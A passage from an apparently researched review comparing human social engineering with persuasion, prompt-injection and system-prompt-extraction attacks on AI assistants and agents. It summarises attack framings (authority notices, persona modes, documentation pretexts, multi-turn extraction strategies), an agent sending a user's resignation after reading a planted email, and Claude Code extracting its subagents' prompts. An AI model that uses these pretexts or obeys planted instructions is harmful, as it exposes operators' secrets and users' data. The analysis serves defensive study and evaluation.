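The control for commitment in 2026 was the bare question, with no story around it, and the models complied 47% of the time. They complied 35% of the time with the authority prompt, which named a famous scientist. That was more often than when the same scene named a stranger, but less often than with the bare question. The scene itself seems to have made the models more cautious, and the scientist's name offset only part of that effect.

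A matched control measures what one cue adds to one particular message. That is the right comparison for a psychologist who wants to know whether models respond to authority. An operator also wants to know whether the whole pretext works better than a plain request, which requires testing a plain request too. This experiment includes one only because it serves as the control for a different principle.

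In 2026, the models complied with 19% to 57% of the control prompts, depending on the principle, even though all of these prompts asked about the same six substances. This 38-point range is slightly wider than the rise from any principle. The control with the highest rate, 57%, includes a statement that university courses commonly discuss the procedure. The next highest, 54%, is formatted as a request to a piece of software. In 2025, GPT-4o mini insulted the user in 19% of conversations when asked directly, and in 90% when the user said that the request was part of a study and that only 8% of models had agreed so far.

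These figures suggest that an educational setting, a technical format or a stated purpose can matter as much as the cues the researchers were testing. A request for a training guide has similar features. But the researchers did not design the controls to be compared with each other, and the controls differ in several ways at once. The study example also generalises poorly, since the 2025 control for the same principle led to help with the drug only 1% of the time.

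The authority cue was also quite different from a claim to be on the staff. In the 2026 prompt, the model played a chemistry student, and a famous scientist walked up and asked without claiming a position that gave them a right to the answer. An outsider who tells the hotel's assistant that they work at the front desk is appealing to a shared workplace at least as much as to rank, so the unity prompt may be a closer comparison. For one of the six substances, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests from the stranger and 66% from the sister, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton.

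Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by the size of their effects, which varied a good deal with how they worded each one. Unity added 22 points and authority 10, but that doesn't establish that a false colleague is more dangerous than a false manager. The authority result came from a particular sentence about a scientist, and another sentence might have added 2 points or 30. Testing several wordings of each principle would help separate the effect of the principle from the effect of the sentence. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a study of how models respond to pressure in hospital cases, words each of six kinds of pressure in three ways and compares them with a neutral version of the same case.

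A larger difference is that developers train a model to withhold a drug recipe from everyone, while only the operator's rule protects a staff rate code. The Wharton prompts did not test persuasion against an operator's secrecy rule, so the 16-point rise does not estimate how much more often an assistant would leak. The choice of substances probably also helped make the effect visible. A model that neither consistently complies with a request nor consistently refuses it can shift in either direction, while one that refuses 99% of the time may keep doing so whoever asks.

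### Authority in text that arrives through a tool

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the wording of an attack on an agent, a model that can act through tools such as email and file search. The agent, GPT-4o mini, worked through 20 office scenarios. In each, the first tool it used returned its normal output followed by an attacker's instruction, such as to send the user's calendar to an outside address. Rashidi worded each instruction in four ways, keeping the action and the destination the same. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's target appeared in an actual command, such as in the recipient field of an email.

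| Framing | How the planted text presented the instruction | Successes in 20 runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | As a plain note | 5 | 11% to 47% |
| Helpful | As something that would make the answer more complete | 11 | 34% to 74% |
| Authority | As an urgent system or compliance notice | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| Persona | As a new operating mode for the model | 15 | 53% to 89% |

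Authority framing succeeded more than twice as often as neutral wording, but with 20 runs each, the intervals overlap. If the framing made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 5.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Rashidi calculates that about 28 runs per framing would give a study an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

The significance test also treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, although both use the same 20 scenarios. A paired test would use only the scenarios where the two framings gave different results. If seven scenarios succeeded only with the authority framing and none only with the neutral wording, the p-value would be 1.6%. If the split was ten to three, it would be about 9%. Both splits fit the published totals, so the evidence could be somewhat stronger or weaker than reported.

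The results for particular kinds of attack are even weaker. Rashidi divided the scenarios into five categories, which leaves four runs for each framing in each category, so a single run changes the success rate by 25 percentage points. For the authority framing in attacks on files, the study's table reports two successes, but its text reports three. Comparing 2 out of 4 with 1 out of 4 provides almost no evidence about which framing works better on files.

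A larger sample would not make the experiment much more like the hotel case. The instruction came from a tool, not from the person using the assistant, and the authority versions imitated system notices, which changed the text's apparent source, urgency and claim to official backing all at once. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured could explain some of the gap even if the models did not defer to rank.

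Rashidi also tried the authority versions on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none succeeded. In 9 of the 20 scenarios with the instruction in the first tool, the model answered without using any tools, so it never received the attacker's text. In the other 11, it used at least one tool but didn't carry out the attack.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of planted text in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They had six models carry out 18 ordinary tasks on copies of well-known websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. They hid 35 different messages in the pages, one for each pairing of Cialdini's seven principles with five technical tricks. They counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked a planted button or link, which happened in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%).

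Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so the published counts convert to success rates. Authority succeeded in 24% of its runs, about the average. Social proof reached 32%, consistency (TRAP's name for commitment) 31%, and unity 18%. Unity had the lowest rate, although it produced one of the two largest effects in the 2026 Wharton study. The most effective principle varied by model. Authority appeared most often in successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, while social proof and consistency appeared most often in those on GPT-5. TRAP can't show whether authority worked better than a plain instruction, because all 35 messages used some principle.

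Two smaller comparisons in TRAP do hold the goal fixed. In one, Korgul and colleagues reworded the planted messages to mention the user's own task, for example by replacing "this content" with the details of the event. They changed no more than a fifth of the text. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on a calendar task and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on a food delivery task. The researchers caution that the sample is small. The starting rates are also puzzlingly low, since they describe these as the two most vulnerable tasks and the benchmark average was 25%. Even so, attacks succeeded considerably more often when small wording changes made them look like part of the user's task.

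The other comparison replaced a link with a button and kept the message the same. On one email task, the success rate rose from 6% to 46% for two models and from 9% to 66% for a third. The differences among the seven principles were all much smaller.

### Emails in which authority cues went with fewer failures

In *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), the agent manages a user's inbox and the attacker sends it phishing emails, which use a false identity to get information or access. These requests are closer to the hotel's than a request for a drug recipe is. In the published examples, the attacker asks for access tokens, credentials and account details on the pretext of a software migration or a partner's onboarding. In one, which Claude Sonnet 5 caught, the attacker asks for an account value in connection with a report to the board, which is close to documentation framing.

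The researchers began with instructions for writing such emails and had a language model revise those instructions repeatedly. They kept a revision only if the emails it produced did more damage when used against a particular agent. They excluded emails that told the agent to ignore its instructions or that imitated system notices, so the attacks had to work as believable messages from people.

An agent counted as detecting an email if it reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed from the sender. It counted as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply. Across 180 emails aimed at six agents, there were 51 missed detections and 21 cases of compliance. A language model then labelled the principles of persuasion in each email.

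The labels conflict with the Wharton result for authority. Authority cues in emails correlated with fewer missed detections (−0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1), as did urgency (−0.20). Commitment, which here meant presenting the request as the next step in existing work, correlated with more missed detections (0.24) and more compliance (0.14).

These correlations are weak. A correlation between two yes-or-no variables is significant at the 5% level if the number of cases multiplied by the square of the correlation exceeds 3.84. For authority and missed detections, the result is 180 × 0.15², or about 4.1, just above the threshold. The test also assumes 180 independent cases, but the emails came from only six sets of instructions, each tuned to a different agent. If the instructions tuned to agents that were easier to deceive happened to produce more emails mentioning ongoing work, that style would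 appear to cause failures that were due to the agents. Tan and colleagues present the figures as associations, not causes.

A follow-up experiment provides better evidence. It tested three versions of a general set of instructions on two agents: the original, which favoured commitment, one without that framing, and one that replaced it with authority and urgency.

| Framing of the emails | GPT-5.4: detected | GPT-5.4: complied | Gemini 3.5 Flash: detected | Gemini 3.5 Flash: complied |
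|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing existing work | 25% | 17% | 67% | 8% |
| That framing removed | 58% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Authority and urgency instead | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Removing the appeal to existing work made the emails easier to catch, and adding authority and urgency made them easier still. For GPT-5.4, the second step accounts for 42 of the 75 percentage points by which detection rose. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen phishing emails per cell. The change in detection for GPT-5.4 is large even for a sample that size, but the change in compliance is only about two emails. The experiment also added authority and urgency together, so urgency alone might have caused the increase in detection at that step.

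### Why authority helped some attacks and exposed others

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compared authority with different things.

| Study | What authority meant | What it replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 | A famous developer's endorsement | An ignorant man's endorsement | More compliance |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2026 | A famous scientist in a story | A stranger in the same story | More compliance |
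| Rashidi | An urgent notice in a tool's output | A plain note | More successes, not statistically significant |
| Tan and colleagues | Authority and urgency in an email | Apparent continuation of existing work | More detection, less compliance |

In the first three results, the alternative to authority gave the model little reason to comply. In the last, the alternative was a request that already looked like ordinary work. All four results would follow if authority were more persuasive than a stranger but less persuasive than a routine task. The average figures for commitment fit this order, since commitment did better than authority in the 2026 Wharton study and in TRAP. However, "commitment" covers different things. In the Wharton study, the model had actually answered an earlier question, while the phishing emails only referred to earlier work.

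Another possibility is that obvious pressure makes a model less likely to comply. Two of the Wharton researchers, Meincke and Shapiro, told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet". Some models' reasoning included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. Time pressure worked only when the researchers placed the countdown in a long list of dull technical details. The increase in compliance for scarcity in the 2026 study therefore comes from a prompt they had already adapted to avoid suspicion, and a cruder prompt might have lowered compliance.

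Someone who asks for a sample guide entry puts no visible pressure on the assistant. They don't have to mention a deadline or a superior, and they can claim a modest job. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) suggests that models may respond differently to peers and to authorities, citing earlier work in which agents presented as peers were more persuasive than those presented as supervisors. A trainee who needs help with a manual could get the code more often than a regional director who demands it if suspicion is what limits these attacks, but we would expect the director to do better if models defer to rank.

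Some support for this comes from experiments in which one AI agent tried to get another to approve a proposal that the second had grounds to reject. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that instructing the first agent to deceive raised approval by about 31 points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for threats. A pretext counts as deception here because it gives the model false information rather than a threat. But agents given any of these instructions could keep trying after a rejection, while baseline agents could not, which inflates all three figures.

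Suspicion doesn't explain every result, though. Rashidi's notices were very conspicuous, with words such as "OVERRIDE" in capitals, yet GPT-4o mini obeyed them in 12 of 20 runs. Perhaps a small model from 2024 doesn't recognise such tactics and newer ones do. If so, the effect of authority depends on the model and may even be reversed in a current assistant.

Differences between models can't account for all of it either, because two of the models tested at Wharton were also tested in AgentPhishing. Tan and colleagues sent emails written from the general instructions to nine further agents. GPT-5 mini detected 9% of the phishing emails and complied with 64%. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected all of them, although it responded unsafely to 9%. Haiku's resistance varied between tasks. It carried out none of the 11 attacks that could have reached it through the first tool in Rashidi's scenarios, but at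 Wharton it complied with 66% of the sister's requests about one of the six substances.

The difference may lie in what each task resembles. Phishing is a familiar kind of fraud, and the first six agents that Tan and colleagues tested caught every phishing email taken from existing public collections. They may have learned to treat authority and urgency in an email as warning signs. A story about a sister with a chemistry question is not a familiar kind of fraud. A hotel's chat window probably falls between the two. Impatient guests write to it every day, so an urgent demand that would look like fraud in an email could pass for an ordinary complaint.

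## How far the comparison with human social engineering holds

An outsider who wants the hotel's staff rate code could also phone the front desk and pretend to be a colleague. This is social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Criminals and security testers practised it decades before anyone tried it on a language model, and psychologists have measured how often people comply.

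### How a caller passes for a colleague

Mitnick (2000), in *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, told a US Senate committee how he had obtained confidential taxpayer information from two federal agencies. He first phoned employees to learn the name of the computer system and the commands that staff used. Once he knew these, he phoned other employees, said he was a colleague with computer problems, and had them enter the commands for him. He also described asking several people in an organisation questions that each sounded innocuous.

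Winkler and Dealy (1995), in *Information Security Technology?...Don't Rely on It*, describe attacks that large financial institutions authorised as tests. Their case study combines several operations, and they say that everything in it happened more than once. The testers could contact the company only by telephone and had at most four person-days for the attack.

The testers first collected the names and positions of senior staff from internet sources and the company's annual report. One of them then phoned the mail room, posing as a new employee who needed to send a parcel, and learned that internal transactions required an employee number and a cost centre number. A caller claiming to be from public relations got an executive's employee number from the executive's secretary by asking for it among harmless questions about the executive's background. A caller posing as an auditor later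 got the cost centre number. With both numbers, the testers posed as the executive and ordered a company phone directory. They then obtained a list of that week's new employees, phoned them claiming to be from the computer department, and offered a security awareness briefing, during which they asked for each person's computer ID and password.

The briefing closely resembles the training-guide request. Both use training as the reason for mentioning the secret, and both place it among duller details. Some employees asked the callers for an employee number as proof, but by then the callers had a list of these numbers. Like the quizzes that Qwen and Mistral set for Abbas and Xu, this check failed because an outsider could prepare for it.

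A check also fails if nobody applies it. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox says its rules required staff to use a verification tool or, if the tool was unavailable, to ask for the manager's name and the account's username. It alleges that a caller obtained several password resets in one day without passing either check. In a transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller says they have no password and the agent offers to provide it. These are one side's claims. Cognizant says it reasonably performed the narrow job Clorox hired it for, and blames Clorox's own security.

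### What experiments on people found

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested obedience in a working hospital. A researcher phoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. None of them had met him. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone order. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one nurses went to give the drug, which was really a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped them.

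Only one nurse questioned who the caller was. In interviews afterwards, about half of those who complied said they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Hofling's team never made the same call without the doctor's title, so the experiment can't show how much the title contributed.

Rank and Jacobson made a similar call to 18 nurses in 1977, and only 2 prepared to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a physician the nurses knew, the drug was one they knew (Valium), and they could consult colleagues. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, attributes the lower compliance to the consultation, but all three conditions changed at once. A familiar name should, if anything, make an order more credible, so compliance probably fell because the nurses knew the drug, because they could ask someone, or both.

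Later research also found that obedience depends on the circumstances. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017), an actor playing a senior physician gave a wrong order to 48 hospital teams in a simulated emergency, and half the teams followed it. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Of the 740 volunteers, 43.6% continued to the highest voltage. The rate varied with how legitimate and how directive the experimenter was, and with the distance between experimenter and volunteer.

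A field experiment on office keys is closer to the hotel case, because the target gives access to someone with no right to it. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people with a script to ask 118 employees for their office keys. Half of the visitors used authority to persuade, and a random half of the employees had been warned about such attacks. Of the employees who had not been warned, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had.

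Authority made no significant difference in the experiment, but with about 59 employees in each group, only a gap of roughly 18 percentage points or more would have been significant at the 5% level. The experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as the 10 points that a famous scientist's name added in the 2026 Wharton study. It is therefore weak evidence that authority has no effect, but better evidence that many people will give a stranger their key without an appeal to authority.

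Bullée ran two further experiments at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. In one, a caller warned employees that their computers were in danger and persuaded them to install software. In the other, he emailed almost 600 employees to ask for personal details. According to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), 19.3% answered a generic email and 28.9% answered one that used their name. In *Psychological manipulation*, a summary written for the security research centre CREST, Bullée compares what people did with what academic researchers, when surveyed, said they would do.

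| Request | Said they would comply | Complied without training | Complied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an office key to a stranger | 3% | 59% | 37% |
| Install software after an unexpected call | 0% | 40% | 17% |

The benefit of training disappeared when more time passed before the attack. (The 59% comes from a larger set of visits than the 2015 paper covers. The university puts it at almost 200 employees, while the thesis abstract on the website of Fraudehelpdesk, a Dutch fraud helpline, gives 162.)

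Hofling found a similar gap between prediction and behaviour. Of 33 nurses and student nurses who only read about the call, 31 said they would refuse the order. In both studies, different people made the predictions and received the call, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. Still, if trained professionals can be this wrong about themselves, a model's statements about what it would disclose, such as those Abbas and Xu obtained from Qwen and Mistral, also need checking against what it does.

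### Where people and models respond alike

**Deference to authority** varies widely in both people and models. Almost all the nurses in one study obeyed an unknown doctor, while almost all of those in Rank and Jacobson's study resisted a known one. In a Wharton study, models complied more often with a famous scientist than with a stranger, but in another test agents most easily caught phishing emails that combined authority with urgency. Rank and Jacobson's nurses may have been protected by knowing the drug and having someone to ask. The rough counterparts for an assistant are a system prompt that explains why the code matters and a way to refer the question to a person. No experiment described so far has tested either on a request for a training guide.

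A plausible routine may matter more than rank. Hofling's nurses said that doctors often gave orders by phone, so a call that broke the rules still looked ordinary. Agents likewise missed phishing emails more often when the emails seemed to continue existing work. The nurses' interviews also showed two ways that routine can do harm. Some nurses never noticed that the dose conflicted with the label, while the others noticed but trusted the doctor. Similarly, a model might print the code in a sample entry because it doesn't connect the secrecy rule with the writing task, or because the claimed purpose seems to satisfy the rule.

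Small first requests work on both people and language models, but not always in the same way. At Wharton, models that had just answered an easy question were much more likely to answer a harder one. Similarly, the executive's secretary was already answering harmless questions when the caller asked for the employee number. But Winkler and Dealy's callers also used what one person told them in calls to others. The mail room explained which numbers mattered, and the secretary's answers made the order for a phone directory look genuine. An outsider could do the same with a hotel's assistant, asking in one conversation what the hotel calls its forms and discounts and using those words in a new one.

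The most obvious similarity, and the hardest to test, is the inclination to help. Help-desk staff are employed to get locked-out colleagues back to work, and developers train assistants to complete the tasks users set, so both normally grant requests. If one caller in a hundred should be refused, refusing every caller would fail the other ninety-nine.

### Similar behaviour can have different causes

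These similarities don't show that a model feels pressure or holds beliefs about rank. The nurses in Hofling's study said that refusing a telephone order seriously annoyed doctors and could make life at work very difficult. An assistant doesn't have to keep working with the doctor it refuses. It might still produce an obedient reply because it learned from text in which people obey doctors, even if nothing in the model resembles worry.

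Even among the 21 nurses, the same act had at least two causes. Outsiders learned this only by interviewing the nurses, whose answers may include some self-justification. A model's account of its own reasons is even harder to rely on, because it is just more text generated by the system under study.

Experiments that change one feature at a time are more informative. Ye and colleagues found that the success of forged reasoning depended much more on its style than on its argument, which neither pressure nor respect for rank would explain. Human explanations may fit other attacks better. But even if a model matched people in every condition of Milgram's experiments, it might only have learned from text how people behave in them.

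Why a model complies affects which remedies for human social engineering an operator can reuse. A hospital can make refusal easier by promising to support any nurse who questions an order. The same promise in a system prompt can't relieve fear, because the model has none, but it might still help if the model has learned that people with such support refuse more often.

### What changes when the target is a model

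Winkler and Dealy recommend that employees call back anyone who asks for protected information, using the number in the company directory. Mitnick gives similar advice in *The Art of Deception*. *World's greatest computer hacker raises alarm*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, describes its most important recommendation as verifying that anyone who claims to be from your organisation really works there. An assistant in a public chat usually has no directory to consult and no colleague to ask. An employee might also know without checking that a request is false, for example because the company isn't writing a training guide that month. But employees who can check don't always do so, if Clorox's account of its help desk is right.

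Employees also remember earlier requests, so someone who had refused to give out a code would probably be suspicious of a second caller who asked for it five minutes later. Many assistants begin each conversation with the same system prompt and no record of the last one, so a requester who is refused can start again with different words. Winkler and Dealy saw the same weakness in companies where staff had no way to alert each other. A failed call there did the attackers no harm, and they even learned from it what to avoid.

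The number of possible attempts is also far greater. Winkler and Dealy's callers reached dozens of employees in a few days, whereas a program can send thousands of messages. If each attempt has a probability q of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A request that works only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. This calculation overstates the danger if the model refuses a particular wording every time, because the requester then has to find another. It also assumes that nobody intervenes, but an operator who monitors the chat may notice 500 requests for training guides even though the model doesn't detect the repetition.

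People differ in ways that copies of a model do not. More than a third of Bullée's unwarned employees kept their keys. Winkler and Dealy's callers looked for new employees and avoided computer staff, who were more likely to understand the value of a password. Every copy of the hotel's assistant uses the same model and system prompt, so a wording that works at one hotel should work about as often at all of them. It may also work on other companies' assistants that use the same model. But the operator can correct the system prompt everywhere at once, while staff need separate training and forget some of it.

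### Should operators treat an agent like a customer service worker?

Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu argue in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering. Detecting such an attack is then as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. They conclude that developers should also limit what a successful attack can do.

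Shadwell and Spânu compare an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for an employer but deals mostly with outsiders, some of whom lie or make threats. The employer supplies rules but still expects some lies to succeed, so separate software limits the refunds a customer can receive. Shadwell and Spânu advise developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and to build those. They expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but say that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

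OpenAI made an earlier version of this comparison when it updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, likening prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, calls the comparison misleading. It argues that scams exploit human inattention, trust and haste, while prompt injection exploits models' technical inability to reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot scams but only OpenAI can fix its models.

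The objection is strong for text planted in a page or an email. In one attack that OpenAI found in its own testing, a user asked an agent for an out-of-office message, and the agent read a planted email and, following its instructions, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A human assistant might believe a false email, but would probably not mistake an instruction in it for the employer's decision to resign.

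It has less force against the training-guide request, where the model can correctly identify the message as the user's and still not know whether the user works for the hotel. Even if engineers separated instructions from other text perfectly, the model would not know this. A new employee answering the same chat would have the same difficulty.

The contrast between trainable people and flawed machines is also too sharp. In Bullée's study, 37% of employees still gave away their keys after a warning, and the effect of training faded. The Decoder has a better case on responsibility. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering and advises users to limit an agent's access, give it specific instructions and review its actions before confirming them. But the same page lists protections that OpenAI provides, and Shadwell and Spânu place the main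 responsibility on system designers. In the hotel case, the user is the attacker, so all the responsibility falls on the operator and the company that made the model.

The customer service comparison therefore suits the hotel better than it suits an agent reading planted emails, but its main example, the cap on refunds, doesn't transfer easily. The cap works because money is divisible. A worker with a $50 limit who is deceived ten times loses at most $500, but an assistant deceived once gives away the whole code. The equivalent limit would be to keep the code out of the assistant's context, or to have the booking form check who is using it. Even for refunds, a cap set for a human worker may be too high. If a program finds a story that works and repeats it in 1,000 chats under different names, the same $50 limit allows a loss of $50,000.

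## Tests that try to extract hidden instructions and company data

To test whether a model keeps information secret, a researcher gives it a system prompt, a code or a set of records to protect, sends it requests, and checks whether the replies reveal any of the protected material. Different scoring methods can produce opposite results for the same reply.

### How researchers score a leak

Suppose the hotel's staff rate code is a six-digit number. In exact matching, a program searches every reply for that number, and a match leaves little doubt that the code has leaked. But the program counts a reply as safe if it writes the digits as words, reverses them or leaves out the last one, although the requester can recover the code from any of these in at most ten tries.

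Exact matching works badly for a long system prompt, because a paraphrase can give an attacker everything useful in it. Researchers often use semantic similarity instead. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of texts A and B is then the cosine of the angle between their lists:

sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) ÷ (‖e_A‖ × ‖e_B‖)

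Here e_A and e_B are the two lists, and a score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the prompt leaked. Two hotel prompts that differ only in the staff code would score close to 1, although the code is the part that matters. Bland descriptions of an assistant also tend to resemble each other. *Just Ask* gives a worked example in which two replies have a similarity of 0.891. Both describe an assistant, made by the same company, that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest and turns down harmful requests.

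A researcher can also plant a secret, such as an invented key, and search the replies for it. The model can't have learned this key in training and has almost no chance of guessing it, so a match shows that the key came from the context. But the result covers only that key. A model might withhold something that looks like a password while explaining the pricing rules next to it. *Just Ask* reports planting keys and tokens in an early version of one experiment, then dropping them because they "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real prompts. The paper gives no numbers for this, which would have been useful because the hotel needs to protect a code.

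### From fixed prompts to an agent that picks its own

Earlier extraction methods used the same approach on every model. Raccoon, a benchmark from 2024, runs a set of handwritten attacks. PLeak, from the same year, finds an effective wording on a stand-in model before sending it to the target. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a separate model to reconstruct a prompt from the target's outputs.

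*Just Ask* gives the job to a software agent with 28 handwritten strategies, 14 for a single message and 14 for longer conversations. The strategies don't change, but the agent learns which of them to use on each target. It picks the strategy s with the highest value of

r̄ₛ + c √(ln N ÷ nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is √2. The first term favours what has worked and the second favours what the agent has hardly tried. After nine attempts, a strategy with two successes in four tries has a value of 1.55, and one that failed on its only try has a value of 2.10. The agent would therefore give the failed strategy another chance.

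To compare the methods, the researchers gave four models a known system prompt of 1,168 tokens and allowed three attempts. The table shows the best similarity to the true prompt.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
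| *Just Ask* | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

The paper emphasises that its agent outscored the other methods on GPT-4o, the hardest target, and that its scores fell least from DeepSeek V3 to GPT-4o. But Raccoon's fixed prompts did much better than the agent on two of the models and about equally well on a third, and their average is higher (0.837 against 0.762). The agent has a clearer advantage when it can make more attempts. On five deployed products, with 15 attempts each, it averaged 0.703, compared with 0.606 for Raccoon.

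### Success on all 41 models

*Just Ask* reports that its agent extracted system prompts from all 41 commercial models it tried in January 2026. According to the paper, 33 models disclosed theirs after a single request to reflect on themselves and describe the instructions that shape their behaviour. The other eight, including GPT-5.2-codex and Claude Opus 4.5, required longer conversations.

The agent usually recovered little detail. It obtained text from the actual prompt of only one of the 41 models, Grok 4.1 Fast. It obtained descriptions of specific rules and priorities from 12 others (29%). The remaining 28 (68%) produced only a basic identity and general commitments to being helpful and avoiding harm, which an attacker could have guessed.

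For some of the 41, there may have been no hidden prompt. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The customer normally supplies the system prompt, though a provider may add its own instructions. A model with no hidden prompt can still describe the behaviour it learned in training, and that description would look much like a weak paraphrase of a prompt.

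The researchers had no true prompts to compare the answers against, so they measured consistency. They compared answers from two runs of the same strategy, compared answers from different strategies, and averaged the two similarity scores. They counted a model's prompt as extracted if this average was at least 0.7, a threshold just below the lowest score of any model, 0.715. The number of successes falls from 41 to 37 at a threshold of 0.75, to 30 at 0.80, and to 19 (46.3%) at 0.85.

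### Why agreement between answers does not prove accuracy

Asking a model the same question twice shows whether its answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The two answers may agree because both draw on the system prompt, or because training taught the model a standard way of talking about itself.

Some of the 41 successes contain plain errors. Eleven of the models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one under any strategy. StepFun's Step3 named DeepSeek as its developer under three strategies and OpenAI under another, and gave the correct answer only when the agent claimed authority. It counted as a success because its consistency score was 0.770. The agent spent 11 turns working up to asking GPT-5.2-codex for a complete template, presented as a fictional example. The researchers treat the template as reflecting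 the real prompt, though the model could have made it up.

The evidence is better where the true text is available. The agent's version of the Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI published. For two open-source coding tools, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the figures were 0.872 and 0.671. In tests with known prompts, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. So the agent can recover real prompts, and consistency is a useful signal when there is a prompt to find. But these results don't show how consistent a model would be with nothing hidden in its context. Running the same strategies on models with an empty system prompt would help test this. If those models also scored above 0.7, the threshold couldn't distinguish a leak from a self-description.

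In the simplest and most convincing extraction, the researchers told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that they wanted to compare its system prompt with those of its subagents (helper models it delegates work to). They asked to see Claude Code's prompt first, and it complied. The subagents at first refused a similar request, but Claude Code then used the extraction strategies on them and obtained their prompts too. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens, and one subagent's recovered prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had taken from the program's code.

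The requesters gave a purpose here but claimed no special identity, and the paper presents the case as an example of what happens when nothing explicitly enforces confidentiality. If Claude Code had no instruction to keep its prompt secret, the prompt it disclosed was hidden but not protected. The paper also describes Grok's openness as a deliberate choice by its developer. The 41 extractions therefore include some from models that may have broken no rule.

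### Documentation framing among the 28 strategies

Documentation framing is one of the single-message strategies. The agent says it is preparing documentation for software developers, or an article on AI transparency, and asks the model to summarise its guidelines or offer them as an example. *Just Ask* groups this strategy with unusual formats and translation, which exploit gaps in refusal training, rather than with the persuasive strategies that set helpfulness against secrecy.

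Other strategies use parts of the same pretext, such as the false developer described earlier and an appeal to regulations and a compliance audit. In a longer strategy, the attacker begins as an ordinary user, then claims to be a developer, and finally a security auditor. The paper gives no separate success rate for documentation framing or for the false auditor. Even separate rates for each strategy would not show how much the document contributes, because the strategies overlap.

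The paper's nearest thing to a result is that the selection rule favoured documentation framing on Claude Sonnet 4 and requests for output in a structured data format on GPT-4o. The paper also compares four ways of attacking Claude Sonnet 4, and the table gives the best similarity to the true prompt within each number of attempts.

| How the agent chose its requests | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
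|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request only | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Request for self-description only | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Strategies at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Strategies by the selection rule | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

With three attempts, simply asking worked best. With more attempts, the varied strategies worked better, and by the tenth even choosing at random beat simply asking. The documentation request probably worked fairly well on this model, since the rule favoured it. But no run in this comparison could try all 14 single-message strategies, and with so few attempts the bonus for untried strategies strongly affects which one the rule picks. A tester would learn more from sending the documentation request and the plain request 100 times each.

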